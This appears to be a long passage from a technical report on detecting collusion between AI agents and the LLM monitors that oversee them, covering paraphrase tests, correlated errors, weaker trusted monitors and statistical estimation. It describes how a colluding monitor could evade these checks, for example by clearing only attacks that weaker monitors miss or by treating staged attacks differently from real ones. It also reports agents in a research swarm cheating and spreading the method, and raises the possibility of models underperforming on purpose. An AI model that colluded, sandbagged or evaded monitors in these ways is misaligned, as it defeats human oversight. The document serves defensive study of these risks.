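The tester should include trajectories that the monitor originally flagged as well as ones it cleared. A language model's verdicts vary from run to run, so if the test used only cleared trajectories, some would be flagged on a second run even without paraphrasing, and there would be no flagged trajectories that could switch to cleared and offset them. It also helps to run the monitor twice on the original text to measure how many verdicts change without paraphrasing.

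A significant result shows that the monitor is sensitive to wording. A colluding monitor would produce this result if rewriting removed the agent's signals. But an honest monitor could also produce it if the rewriter dropped the agent's explanation for an unusual step or described a routine command in more alarming terms. In logs that consist almost entirely of harmless work, most of the 30 new flags are probably false alarms.

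Anwar and colleagues measured a shift of this kind in a test with no hidden signal. They had a model make loan decisions from 2,000 ordinary summaries and from aggressive rewrites of them. Overall accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points, but the model became more lenient. On the rewrites, it correctly decided 74% of the applications it should have accepted and only 59% of those it should have rejected. A tester who saw a monitor's verdicts shift in one direction like this might easily suspect collusion.

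Changing only the layout of a text can affect a model's performance. When Anthropic asked a model to divide its reasoning into blocks without rewriting any of it, accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 7%. A careful tester would therefore include a version of each trajectory with the original words in a new layout.

### A baseline from an unrelated model

The best way to separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of a signal is to repeat the comparison with an unrelated model as the agent, keeping the tasks, rewriter and monitor the same. The unrelated model presumably shares no signal with the monitor, so any change in verdicts on its work should come from the rewriting.

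Suppose that 28 of the unrelated model's 1,000 trajectories move from clear to flag and 12 move the other way. Rewriting then adds a net 16 flags for the unrelated model, compared with 20 for the original agent. A difference of 4 is well within chance, so the tester has no reason to suspect a signal. If instead 10 move each way, rewriting adds no net flags for the unrelated model, and the difference is 20, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 35. In that case, the monitor seems to respond to something specific to this agent's wording.

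That still wouldn't prove collusion, because the monitor may be lenient toward text that resembles its own even when the text carries no hidden message, or the agent may write in a style that this rewriter handles badly. The baseline also can't be perfectly clean, because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and sometimes from each other's outputs.

The tester can then examine each trajectory whose verdict changed by restoring the original wording one passage at a time until the monitor clears it again, and ask people to read the passage responsible. If that passage contains an explanation that the rewriter left out, the change needs no further investigation. If the monitor keeps changing its verdict because of wording that makes no difference to a human reader, the pattern is worth investigating, though it could be a harmless quirk.

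### When verdicts don't change

Finding no significant change is weak evidence of honesty if the logs contain no attacks. An agent doing ordinary work has no reason to send a signal, and the monitor has nothing to cover up, so an honest monitor and a colluding one would both clear the originals and the rewrites. In the earlier example, about one trajectory in 50,000 contained an attack, so a set of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of containing at least one. The tester mainly learns that rewriting probably won't cause many extra false alarms, which is useful to know before deploying it.

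Comparing the monitor's verdicts before and after paraphrasing is more informative on real attacks with known outcomes, especially attacks that the monitor cleared and that the agent carried out while expecting to be watched. If a signal caused those misses, the monitor should flag some of the attacks once they are paraphrased. The tester should run the monitor on each original several times, since some of the misses may have been due to chance.

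Few developers will have many such attacks, so the tester should use the exact version of the test, which treats the direction of each changed verdict as a coin toss. Five changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.06, and six give 0.03. So at least six verdicts have to change for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, and more if any change the other way.

If the monitor clears the rewritten attacks as well, the explanation could still be any of the following:

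- The monitor honestly fails to understand these attacks.
- The rewriter removed the evidence along with the signal.
- The signal survived the rewriting.
- The monitor colludes without needing a signal.

The tester can rule out the second explanation by checking that people still recognise the misconduct in the rewrites. The third is harder to rule out. A tester could place known marks in harmless text and measure how often the rewriter changes them, but the result would apply only to marks of that kind.

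### The limit of rewriting

Paraphrasing can't remove the action being described. If an agent deleted a security rule, a faithful paraphrase still has to include the deletion, and a monitor that colludes by recognizing attacks needs no other information.

Rewriting may remove some of the stylistic clues that the agent is a copy of the monitor. That could help if the monitor protects only copies of itself and can't identify the agent in any other way. But the monitor can often infer which model the agent is from the setting, since a company may use only one or two models for its internal agents. A monitor that would protect any AI agent doesn't need to identify the model at all.

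Suppose a tester estimates a 20% probability of collusion, with 10% from messages and 10% from recognition. Perfect jamming would lower the total only to 10%, because rewriting the text, however thoroughly, would not reduce the risk from recognition.

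## Using monitors of different origin

A developer can also have a second monitor check the agent's work, since rewriting a trajectory can't stop a monitor from recognising a fellow model's attack and clearing it. The second monitor should have little in common with the agent or the first monitor. It might come from another company, be trained on different data, belong to an older generation of models or read different evidence. The hope is that such monitors will rarely miss the same attacks by accident and will have less reason to clear the same attacks on purpose. Several studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes, but nobody appears to have measured how often models of different origin would protect one another.

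### The objection to self-monitoring

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored its internal coding agents, then mainly with GPT-5.4 Thinking. One reader publicly objected that the company was using its latest AI to monitor itself, and asked whether a model that began to scheme would simply not report it. Marcus Williams, who worked on the monitoring at OpenAI, agreed that this was a concern and that the company needed to measure collusion. He still thought it best to rely mainly on the most powerful models, partly because most of the misconduct OpenAI saw came from agents trying too hard to complete the task. But he added that several different monitors, including older models, read every trajectory.

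The reader welcomed this because it would combine the strongest model's quality with the variety of the older ones. Another participant doubted that older models would be cheaper, and warned that small models trained to imitate the main ones might inherit their misalignment.

Williams's reply partly answers the objection, because a scheming model can no longer approve its own attack alone. The other monitors help only to the extent that they catch attacks the main one lets through. Williams gave no figures for how often the monitors disagreed. If they are all OpenAI models, they probably share much of their training data.

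### What overlapping misses cost

Suppose, for illustration, that two monitors each miss 20% of attacks, and the developer reviews a trajectory if either one flags it. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4% of attacks, and the pair has a sensitivity of 96%. If they always miss the same attacks, the second monitor adds nothing and the sensitivity stays at 80%. In general, the share of attacks that both miss is

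m² + r × m(1 − m),

where m is the miss rate of each monitor and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independence to 1 for complete overlap. At r = 0.44, both miss 11% of attacks. The second monitor then catches about 45% of the attacks that the first one misses, instead of 80%.

For larger panels, statisticians use the effective number of votes, which applies the same correction as the earlier one for many agents in one incident:

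n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Here k is the number of monitors and r is the average pairwise correlation between their errors. Nine monitors at r = 0.44 count as about two independent monitors (9 / 4.52). Adding more monitors with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.3.

The figure of 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli tested nine models from seven families as judges of text, recorded which items each one got wrong, and put the average correlation between their errors, taken over all 36 pairs, into this formula. The correlation was 0.44 on 1,000 items where the judges had to pick the better of two answers. In the main experiment, where they had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, the correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 votes.

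The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time in the main experiment, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

The correct answer in the main experiment was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the judges' shared errors may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But ambiguity can't explain all of these errors, because the better-answer task had fixed correct answers and the correlation there was slightly higher.

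The effective number of votes describes how much a panel gains by averaging its monitors' judgments. But a monitoring system usually sends a case to review after a single flag, and panels with the same effective number of votes can then perform very differently. The table compares three illustrative sets of monitors, in which every monitor misses 20% of attacks on its own. In the middle column, all the monitors miss the same tenth of attacks and are independent on the rest. In the last column, attacks range smoothly from easy to hard to detect.

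| Monitors | Independent misses | Shared blind spot | Smooth range of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| 3 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| 9 | over 99.99% | 90% | 97% |

The correlation is 0.44 in both of the last two columns, so nine monitors count as about two votes in each. But with a shared blind spot, the third monitor adds almost nothing and no number of monitors would catch more than 90% of attacks. A tester should therefore check which attacks every monitor missed, as well as the average correlation. Each extra monitor also brings false alarms. If nine monitors each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless work, independently of one another, together they would flag almost 9% of it.

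Measuring the overlap takes a fair number of known attacks. If two monitors each miss 20 of 100 attacks, they should share about 4 misses by chance, or 11 if r is 0.44. Sharing 11 or more would happen by chance less than 0.01% of the time. With only 20 attacks and 4 misses each, two or more shared misses would occur by chance 16% of the time, so the tester could conclude little. Testers can use synthetic attacks to reach a large enough sample, because the aim is to measure honest weaknesses, not collusion.

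### Why separate development is not enough

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. Some had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Most versions almost never failed on a million test inputs, but two or more failed on the same input about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers had made some of the same mistakes, and some inputs were hard for everyone.

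Language models have more in common than those students did, because companies train them on overlapping public text and sometimes on one another's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% at random.

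These percentages don't translate into r for monitors. A monitor can only flag or clear, so two monitors that are both wrong about an attack always give the same wrong verdict. What may carry over is the pattern of which models resemble each other. Kim and colleagues estimated how much each shared feature added to the rate of agreement on errors, in percentage points:

| Feature of the pair | 71 models | 349 models |
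|---|---|---|
| Same company | 2 | 7 |
| Same base architecture | not available | 8 |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 14 | 5 |

In the smaller set, a model's accuracy mattered far more than which company made it. This makes it hard for a developer to find a second monitor that is both strong and different, because strong models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies made them.

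A company's name can also be a poor guide to a model's origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Kohli also found little benefit from mixing companies. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth only 1.9 votes, slightly less than all nine judges together. The gap between families was wider on the better-answer task, so the benefit of using another developer's model probably depends on the task.

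### Similarity between the monitor and the agent

A monitor can also be too similar to the agent it watches. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this with a measure they call CAPA, or chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each chose at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. CAPA adjusts for chance agreement because good models often agree just by being right. For instance, two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right 81% of the time. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher values mean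 their mistakes are more alike. For two monitors that have the same miss rate and only flag or clear each attack, CAPA equals the correlation r in the formula above.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, other models' written answers to difficult questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

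This favouritism can arise from shared mistakes, without any loyalty between models. A judge that makes the same mistake as another model will approve that model's wrong answer. A monitor that would have made the agent's mistake itself may likewise fail to flag it. Goel and colleagues also report that leading models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable.

Part of the similarity between models may come from the questions, since hard ones defeat almost everyone. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tried to separate the two explanations in an audit of 18 models from six families. For each pair, they:

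1. estimated how hard each question was from the failures of the other 16 models;
2. estimated how often each model in the pair would fail at that level of difficulty;
3. multiplied the two probabilities to get the expected rate of joint failure;
4. compared this with the actual rate, giving more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising.

Many pairs of models failed together more often than question difficulty could explain. This pattern was strong within some model families, but it also appeared between models from different companies. The recent models GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to choose the same wrong answers as each other, and the older Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o also tended to match each other. Models from the same period may therefore resemble each other, which gives some support to using a model from an older generation as a second monitor. Kuai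 and colleagues did not identify the cause.

They then had three models act as judges on a separate set of questions. The judges' approvals tended to be less reliable for models with which they shared more failures (a rank correlation of about 0.5). Weighting the three judges by accuracy alone raised the share of correct verdicts from 84.7% to 88.1%. Also giving less weight to judges that resembled the model they were judging, to correct for shared failures, raised it only to 88.2%. In this test, at least, weighting could not make up for a lack of independent judges.

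### Monitors that read different evidence

Three monitors from three companies may still fail together if they all rely on the same false document. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) examined this with an invented task in which monitors approved or blocked payments. Four small models from different families each served as three monitors, one reading the invoice, one the company's record of the vendor and one the vendor's website. All twelve monitors also read the agent's explanation of the payment.

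Zanolini counted how often each pair of monitors was wrong together under attack and looked for what predicted it:

| What the pair had in common | Rank correlation with failing together under attack |
|---|---|
| Same document | 0.70 |
| Same model family | 0.01 |
| Errors on the same ordinary payments | −0.11 |

The first result follows partly from the design, because a falsified invoice can mislead only the monitors that read it. It was less predictable that model family would make no difference to which monitors failed together. Every attack that reliably led monitors to approve a fraud affected only the monitors that read a single document. The same was true when Zanolini later tried much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

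Zanolini therefore recommends counting documents instead of votes. A rule that approved a payment only if the monitors in favour had read at least two different documents wrongly blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule that let through the same small share of frauds. However, one attack could defeat any rule for combining the twelve monitors. A note in the agent's explanation led ten of them to reject correct payments at least half the time. The two that still usually approved had both read the invoice, so no rule could distinguish these payments from a fraud with a forged invoice. Adding a fixed program that compared the payment with the company's vendor record solved this for all the attacks Zanolini had tried. No note can make such a program reject a correct payment, so correct payments still had approvals based on two different documents.

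A payment comes with several independent records, but the usual record of an agent's work is its trajectory. Every monitor that reads the trajectory relies on the same record, which may be partly false, as some of the Hugging Face transcripts were. A second monitor could instead use network logs, permission records or the changes the agent made to live systems, as long as the agent can't edit this evidence.

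Giving monitors separate evidence may also make collusion harder. A monitor that receives only network logs does not see the agent's reasoning or prose, so it has fewer chances to find a hidden signal or recognise the style of its own model family. But it also has less information about why the agent acted, and will probably miss attacks that look like ordinary traffic.

### Choosing a second monitor

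The options run roughly as follows, from the most independence to the least:

1. A fixed program that checks records the agent cannot alter. It has no aims and cannot collude, but it catches only what its rules describe.
2. A model from another developer that reads different evidence from the first monitor.
3. A model from another developer that reads the same trajectory. The developer should check whether either model learned from the other's output, and measure how far their misses overlap.
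4. An older model from the same developer. Its mistakes may differ more because it comes from another period, but it may not understand the hardest attacks.
5. A smaller or specially trained version of the agent's own model, which may have inherited both its mistakes and its aims.
6. A second copy of the same monitor. This helps only with verdicts that vary from run to run.

The order is a judgement, because no study has compared all six on real attacks by agents. Different evidence ranks above a different developer mainly because of results on one synthetic payments task. A company may also not want to send confidential trajectories to a competitor. It could instead run a model with public weights on its own computers, if it can find one that is strong enough.

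### From shared errors to collusion

Suppose a tester gives each of two monitors a 20% chance of colluding. If one monitor's honesty says nothing about the other's, the chance that both collude is 4%. If they would always collude or refuse together, it is 20%. In between, it is

0.04 + 0.16s,

where s is the correlation between their dispositions to collude. This has the same form as the earlier formula for shared misses, and it is tempting to use the measured r in place of s. But r describes what the monitors get wrong when they are trying to do the job, while s depends on what they would do if they understood an attack and had a reason to let it through.

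A low r does not imply a low s. Two models from different companies could have different gaps in their knowledge but both be inclined to protect other AI systems. Ordinary tasks would never reveal this shared inclination, because they give the models nothing to protect. Conversely, two copies of an honest model will miss the same difficult attacks, so r is close to 1, but neither will clear an attack that it recognises.

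Errors on ordinary payments are probably a poor guide to loyalty. In Zanolini's experiment, they did not even predict which monitors an attack would mislead together, and those monitors were not trying to protect anyone. r might still be weak evidence about s, because similar training might produce both similar mistakes and similar aims. Aharon and colleagues also found that models from the same family were better at making matching choices without communicating, which could help them collude. A model's ancestry is probably better evidence about s than r is. If an agent has a hidden aim, an exact copy of it very likely has the same aim, whatever the error rates are.

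Besides the benefit of a low s, a second monitor makes collusion riskier. When one monitor flags an attack and the other clears it, a person can investigate both the agent and the monitor that cleared it, so a colluding monitor that can't predict the other's verdict takes a risk each time it clears an attack. The risk is small if the other monitor is much weaker, because the colluding monitor can flag the obvious attacks and clear only those it predicts the weaker one will miss. This is the main weakness of relying on older models.

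Disagreements can also provide direct evidence of favouritism. Suppose a tester has 100 known attacks by an agent from company A and 100 by an agent from company B, and runs a monitor from each company on all of them.

| | Attacks by A's agent flagged | Attacks by B's agent flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor from A | 60 | 80 |
| Monitor from B | 80 | 60 |

If A's agent carried out subtler attacks, both monitors would flag fewer of them. If A's monitor were worse, it would flag fewer attacks by both agents. Neither difference would make each monitor more lenient towards its own company's agent. That leniency still doesn't prove collusion, because the honest bias that Goel and colleagues found would have the same effect. A monitor would not show this pattern if it protected all AI agents equally, or if it recognised the cases as old or staged and flagged them all.

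### Agents that reported other agents

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026) provides some evidence on whether models will report one another. The researchers set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical problems. According to Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, all the agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had been instructed not to cheat. After the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, one found a way to get credit for false solutions, and the method spread to others in less than half an hour.

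Of the 100 agents, 62 never became aware of the cheating. Another 14 cheated, including 5 that had followed the rules at first. The other 24 reported the cheating or warned others about it without being told to. Some of them filed formal complaints, and at least one stopped work until someone restored the system's integrity.

Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating, 24 opposed it, even though the cheats were copies of the same model. This is evidence that copies don't automatically protect each other. It doesn't show how often monitors would do the same, because the agents read one another's messages and probably influenced one another. By the earlier reasoning about clusters, the experiment is closer to one case than to 38 independent ones.

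The agents were also competing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes DeepMind's account that some adopted the method under competitive pressure despite early reluctance. Honest agents had a reason to complain, because each problem closed once the system accepted a solution, and they could lose credit to a cheat. One of them discovered the cheating after losing a difficult problem this way. A monitor does not compete with the agent it watches. The agents also did not have to choose between honesty and an aim they shared with the cheats, such as keeping their model in use. That choice matters most for collusion.

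On the other hand, these agents raised the alarm although it wasn't their job, while a monitor is explicitly told to, which is some reason to expect monitors to report ordinary cheating. But the agents that cheated and the agents that opposed them ran on the same model, so its behaviour evidently depended on the situation. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the agents in contact with one another joined the attack.

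The agents' reports in DeepMind's experiment had no effect on the cheating, because the agents could not block a false solution and nobody was reading the reports as they arrived. According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, the researchers recommend giving agents communication channels that people monitor and can audit. A developer with several monitors therefore needs to give each one its own route to a human reviewer. If the main monitor can discard the others' flags before anyone sees them, it can still let an attack through on its own.

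## Using weaker trusted monitors as a second witness

A model from another company may still be inclined to protect the agent. A developer can try to avoid that risk by using only models too weak to scheme. Several of these models together can replace the untrusted monitor, or a tester can compare the monitor's verdicts with theirs. The comparison is less reliable, because weak models tend to miss exactly the attacks that a colluding monitor could approve without being caught.

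### What "trusted" rests on

Developers mostly trust a model because it does poorly at the things scheming requires, such as planning over many steps or working out that it is being tested. This is a better basis than good behaviour, which a scheming model would also show. But the judgement can be wrong in at least three ways:

- The model may be more capable than it seemed, because the testers gave it too little time to reason or no tools. Training it to read trajectories may also make it more capable than the version they tested.
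- The developer may have trained it on the output of a stronger model and passed on a tendency to approve certain kinds of work. A monitor with such a habit can let an attack through without planning anything.
- The model may have underperformed on purpose. This seems unlikely for a very weak model, but the tests can't fully exclude it, because they are also behavioural tests.

Trusting a monitor in this sense means trusting its aims, not its skill. An honest monitor can still be fooled, and a weak one will probably be fooled more often.

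### Replacing the untrusted monitor

The simplest way to combine trusted monitors is to send a trajectory to review if any of them flags it. Suppose three monitors each flag 60% of attacks and 1% of harmless trajectories. Suppose also that they are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether a trajectory is an attack, one monitor's verdict gives no information about another's. All three then miss an attack with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, so together they flag 93.6% of attacks. They also flag 1 − 0.99³ of harmless trajectories, or just under 3%.

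Now suppose 30% of attacks lie in a shared blind spot. Each monitor still flags 60% of all attacks, because it catches six out of seven of the rest. In both cases, the false alarm figures in the table are calculated assuming that the two monitors' false alarms are independent.

| Rule for sending to review | Attacks flagged if misses are independent | Attacks flagged with a shared blind spot | False alarms per million harmless trajectories |
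|---|---|---|---|
| Any monitor flags | 93.6% | 69.8% | 29,701 |
| At least two flag | 64.8% | 66.1% | 298 |
| All three flag | 21.6% | 44.1% | 1 |

No rule can exceed 70% with the blind spot, however many monitors the developer adds. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) defines a second reviewer's contribution as the chance that it catches a fault the first one missed. In this example, that chance is 60% if misses are independent and 21% with the blind spot, although the second monitor's sensitivity is the same in both cases.

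The false alarms may be a bigger obstacle. At the attack rate used earlier, one in 50,000, a million trajectories contain about 20 attacks, so only about one flag in 1,600 would be real. Researchers who read 50 trajectories a week would need more than eleven years to read all the flagged ones. Requiring two flags removes 99% of the false alarms, but if misses are independent it also loses nearly a third of the attacks. A developer could instead keep the combined false-positive rate at 1% by making each monitor stricter, so that it flags only about 0.33% of harmless work, but each monitor would then catch fewer attacks.

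Under the any-flag rule, if the developer wrongly trusts one of the three monitors and it secretly clears every attack, the other two together still flag 84% of attacks, assuming independence. That protection disappears if all three are versions of the same wrongly trusted model.

Running one trusted monitor many times also doesn't help much. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez collected 52,500 judgments from seven models, ten for each item and set of instructions. On their main set of questions, ten judgments by the same model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. By the formula for effective votes, even unlimited runs would be worth less than two independent judgments.

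Shared blind spots about as large as the one in the example do occur. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI auditors looked for faults in 110 defective code samples. After 20 readings by models from three families, 57 of the defects were still unflagged, and after 40 readings by models from six families, 32 (29%) were. Some of these may still be detectable, because a defect that each reading has a 5% chance of catching has a 36% chance of going unflagged in 20 independent readings.

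The researchers originally classified 44 of the 57 cases as ones where the specification didn't settle what the code should do. This probably matters for monitors too. If nobody wrote down whether an agent was allowed to do something, three more models reading the same instructions may not help.

### How well weak models judge

The OpenAI experiment described at the beginning is a fairly direct test of a weaker monitor on a stronger agent. GPT-4o, the monitor, did well only while the agent stated its intentions in its reasoning. Other studies measure how well small models judge text or answers, without a stronger agent trying to deceive them.

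Zhang and Martinez gave their seven models a reference answer to a reasoning question and had them judge whether another answer agreed with it. The total error rate below is the share of wrong answers accepted plus the share of right answers rejected, so a judge that guesses has a total of 100%.

| Judge | Parameters | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 44% |
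| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 18% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 11% |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion | 11% |
| Gemma 4 | 26 billion | 9% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 13% |

The smallest model accepted 79% of the wrong answers, so it would be nearly useless as a monitor. From about 9 billion parameters upwards, size made little difference, which suggests that a weak model could still be a competent monitor.

However, a monitor has no reference answer. When Zhang and Martinez withheld it on a harder set of questions, none of the seven models accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. That set contained only about 24 right answers, so the estimate for each model is rough, but judging is clearly much harder when the model has to solve the problem itself. A trusted monitor may therefore do well at checking whether an agent broke a written rule but badly at checking whether difficult research is sound.

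The direction of the errors also matters. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, checked short science answers against lists of required points. It marked 10.4% of the missing points as present, but only 0.1% of the present points as missing. A monitor this lenient would produce few false alarms and many misses. Of the 85 errors, 25 fell on 5 of the 130 checklist items, so repeated judging would probably not have averaged them out.

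A weaker judge can recognise more successes than a stronger one on long trajectories. In the analysis of web agents that Ameur and colleagues cite, GPT-4o recognised 36% of successes among the longest trajectories, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini recognised 48%. However, GPT-4o-mini could have recognised more successes because it was more lenient.

### Counting the attacks that nobody flagged

To use trusted monitors as a yardstick, the tester has to estimate how many attacks both they and the untrusted monitor missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then make a second catch and see what share of it has marks. This is called capture-recapture, and it also works with lists. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* used two lists of deaths and the formula

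total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both.

Each monitor's list contains the attacks it flagged, after people have removed the false alarms. If there are 100 attacks and two independent monitors catch 50 each, they should have about 25 in common, and the formula correctly gives 50 × 50 / 25 = 100. If 40 of the attacks are invisible to both, each monitor's 50 catches come from the remaining 60, and the overlap rises to about 42.

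| | No attacks invisible to both | 40 attacks invisible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by each monitor | 50 | 50 |
| Caught by both | 25 | 42 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 60 |
| Estimated sensitivity of each monitor | 50% | 83% |
| True sensitivity | 50% | 50% |

The blind spot makes the monitors look better, because the formula treats their agreement as a sign that few attacks are left to find.

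Epidemiologists know this error well. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that positive dependence between two lists leads to an underestimate. It adds that hospital data may have this problem, because the doctors who record a diagnosis often also report the case to the other registers. Checking for dependence requires at least one more list. But a third monitor that misses the same cases would not reveal the problem, because it would add no information about them.

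A colluding monitor creates such cases on purpose. Suppose the trusted monitors can understand only 60 of the 100 attacks and flag 45 of those. An honest and very capable monitor flags all 100. A colluding monitor with the same abilities flags the 60 that a weak model could understand and clears the other 40. Both flag all 45 attacks that the trusted monitors flagged, so the tester estimates a sensitivity of 100% for each. That estimate is right for the honest monitor, but the colluding one catches only 60% of the attacks. With the colluding monitor, the tester would also estimate that there were 60 attacks in total and have no reason to doubt it.

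The untrusted monitor's sensitivity is better reported as a range, to allow for attacks that the trusted monitors can't detect. If it flags 95% of the attacks that trusted monitors caught, and a share h of all attacks is invisible to those monitors, its overall sensitivity lies between 0.95(1 − h) and 0.95(1 − h) + h. This assumes that the attacks they caught are typical of the ones they could have caught. The range is about 86% to 96% if h is 10%, and 57% to 97% if h is 40%. h has to be estimated another way, such as by having people read randomly chosen trajectories.

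The comparison is still good at catching careless collusion. A monitor that protects its fellow model out of habit will sometimes clear an attack that a trusted monitor flags, which gives the tester a confirmed miss to investigate. A more calculating monitor may clear attacks it expects the trusted monitors to miss, but its risk of exposure grows with each one. If the trusted monitors have an independent 10% chance of flagging each such attack, the chance that they flag at least one of 20 is 88%. A developer can make the trusted monitors harder for the untrusted one to predict by varying which of them read a trajectory and not telling it which were used.

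### Estimating error rates without labels

Capture-recapture needs people to confirm the flagged attacks first. A latent class model tries to do without that, by treating the true status of each trajectory as a hidden variable and estimating it together with the monitors' error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed such a model for medical records, where several observers may disagree about a patient and nobody knows who is right. Applied to monitors, their procedure goes as follows:

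1. Start with a rough probability that each trajectory is an attack, such as the share of monitors that flagged it.
2. Estimate each monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate as if these probabilities were correct.
3. Use the estimated rates to recalculate the probability for each trajectory, giving more weight to the better monitors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

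To estimate the monitors' error rates from their verdicts, the tester needs at least as many independent numbers as unknowns. Two monitors produce four combinations of verdicts, but because the shares of those combinations must add up to 100%, only three of them are independent. There are five unknowns, which are two error rates for each monitor and the share of attacks. Three monitors produce seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

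In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) showed how to estimate error rates with only two tests by applying both to two populations with different rates of disease. If each test's error rates are the same in both populations, the results provide six numbers to solve for six unknowns. They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7% and 71.7% of the two groups were infected, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. A separate study of 362 patients with disease confirmed by laboratory culture found that the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%, so the method worked well in this case.

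The equations also have a mirror-image solution, in which every attack is labeled harmless and every harmless trajectory is labeled an attack. To exclude it, the tester has to assume that the monitor flags attacks more often than harmless work. This assumption is normally safe, but collusion can violate it. A monitor does slightly worse than chance if it clears every attack by the model it is colluding with and wrongly flags 1% of that model's harmless work.

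Hui and Walter's design has a further problem when the monitor may collude. The obvious two populations to use are a set of staged attacks and a sample of real traffic. Attacks are so rare in real traffic that the estimate of sensitivity would come almost entirely from the staged set. A monitor that flags staged attacks and clears real ones violates the assumption that error rates are equal in both populations, and the estimate would overstate its sensitivity to real attacks.

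### When dependence looks like accuracy

With three monitors, the model gets its information from how often they agree. Write J for a monitor's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, θ for the share of trajectories that are attacks, and c for the rate at which two monitors both flag a trajectory, minus the rate expected if their flags had nothing to do with each other. Under conditional independence, for monitors A and B,

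c_AB = θ(1 − θ) J_A J_B.

All agreement beyond chance then comes from the truth, since nothing else connects the monitors. The accuracy of A follows from the three pairs:

J_A² = c_AB c_AC / (θ(1 − θ) c_BC).

The three-way pattern of verdicts gives θ. But if A and B agree partly because they make the same mistakes, c_AB goes up, which raises the model's estimates of their accuracy and lowers its estimate of C's.

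The effect can be large. Suppose half of the trajectories in a test set are attacks, and each of three monitors, A, B and C, flags 80% of the attacks and 20% of the non-attacks. The errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.44, as Kohli found among AI judges on one task, and C's errors are independent of both.

| | True sensitivity | Estimated sensitivity | True false-positive rate | Estimated false-positive rate |
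|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 80% | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| Monitor B | 80% | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| Monitor C | 80% | 72.5% | 20% | 27.5% |

The model penalises the only independent witness. With seven unknowns for seven numbers, it also fits the data perfectly, so the tester sees no sign of a problem.

Albert and Dodd (2004) warn in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that if the assumed dependence between tests is wrong, the estimates of sensitivity, specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) and prevalence can all be biased. With only a few tests, the usual checks of fit may not distinguish a model with the right dependence from one with the wrong one. Adding terms for dependence doesn't solve this by itself, because the extra terms can leave too little data for a unique answer, as Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) note in *An Iterative, Frequentist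 Approach for Latent Class Analysis*. With only three monitors, adding even one such term has this effect.

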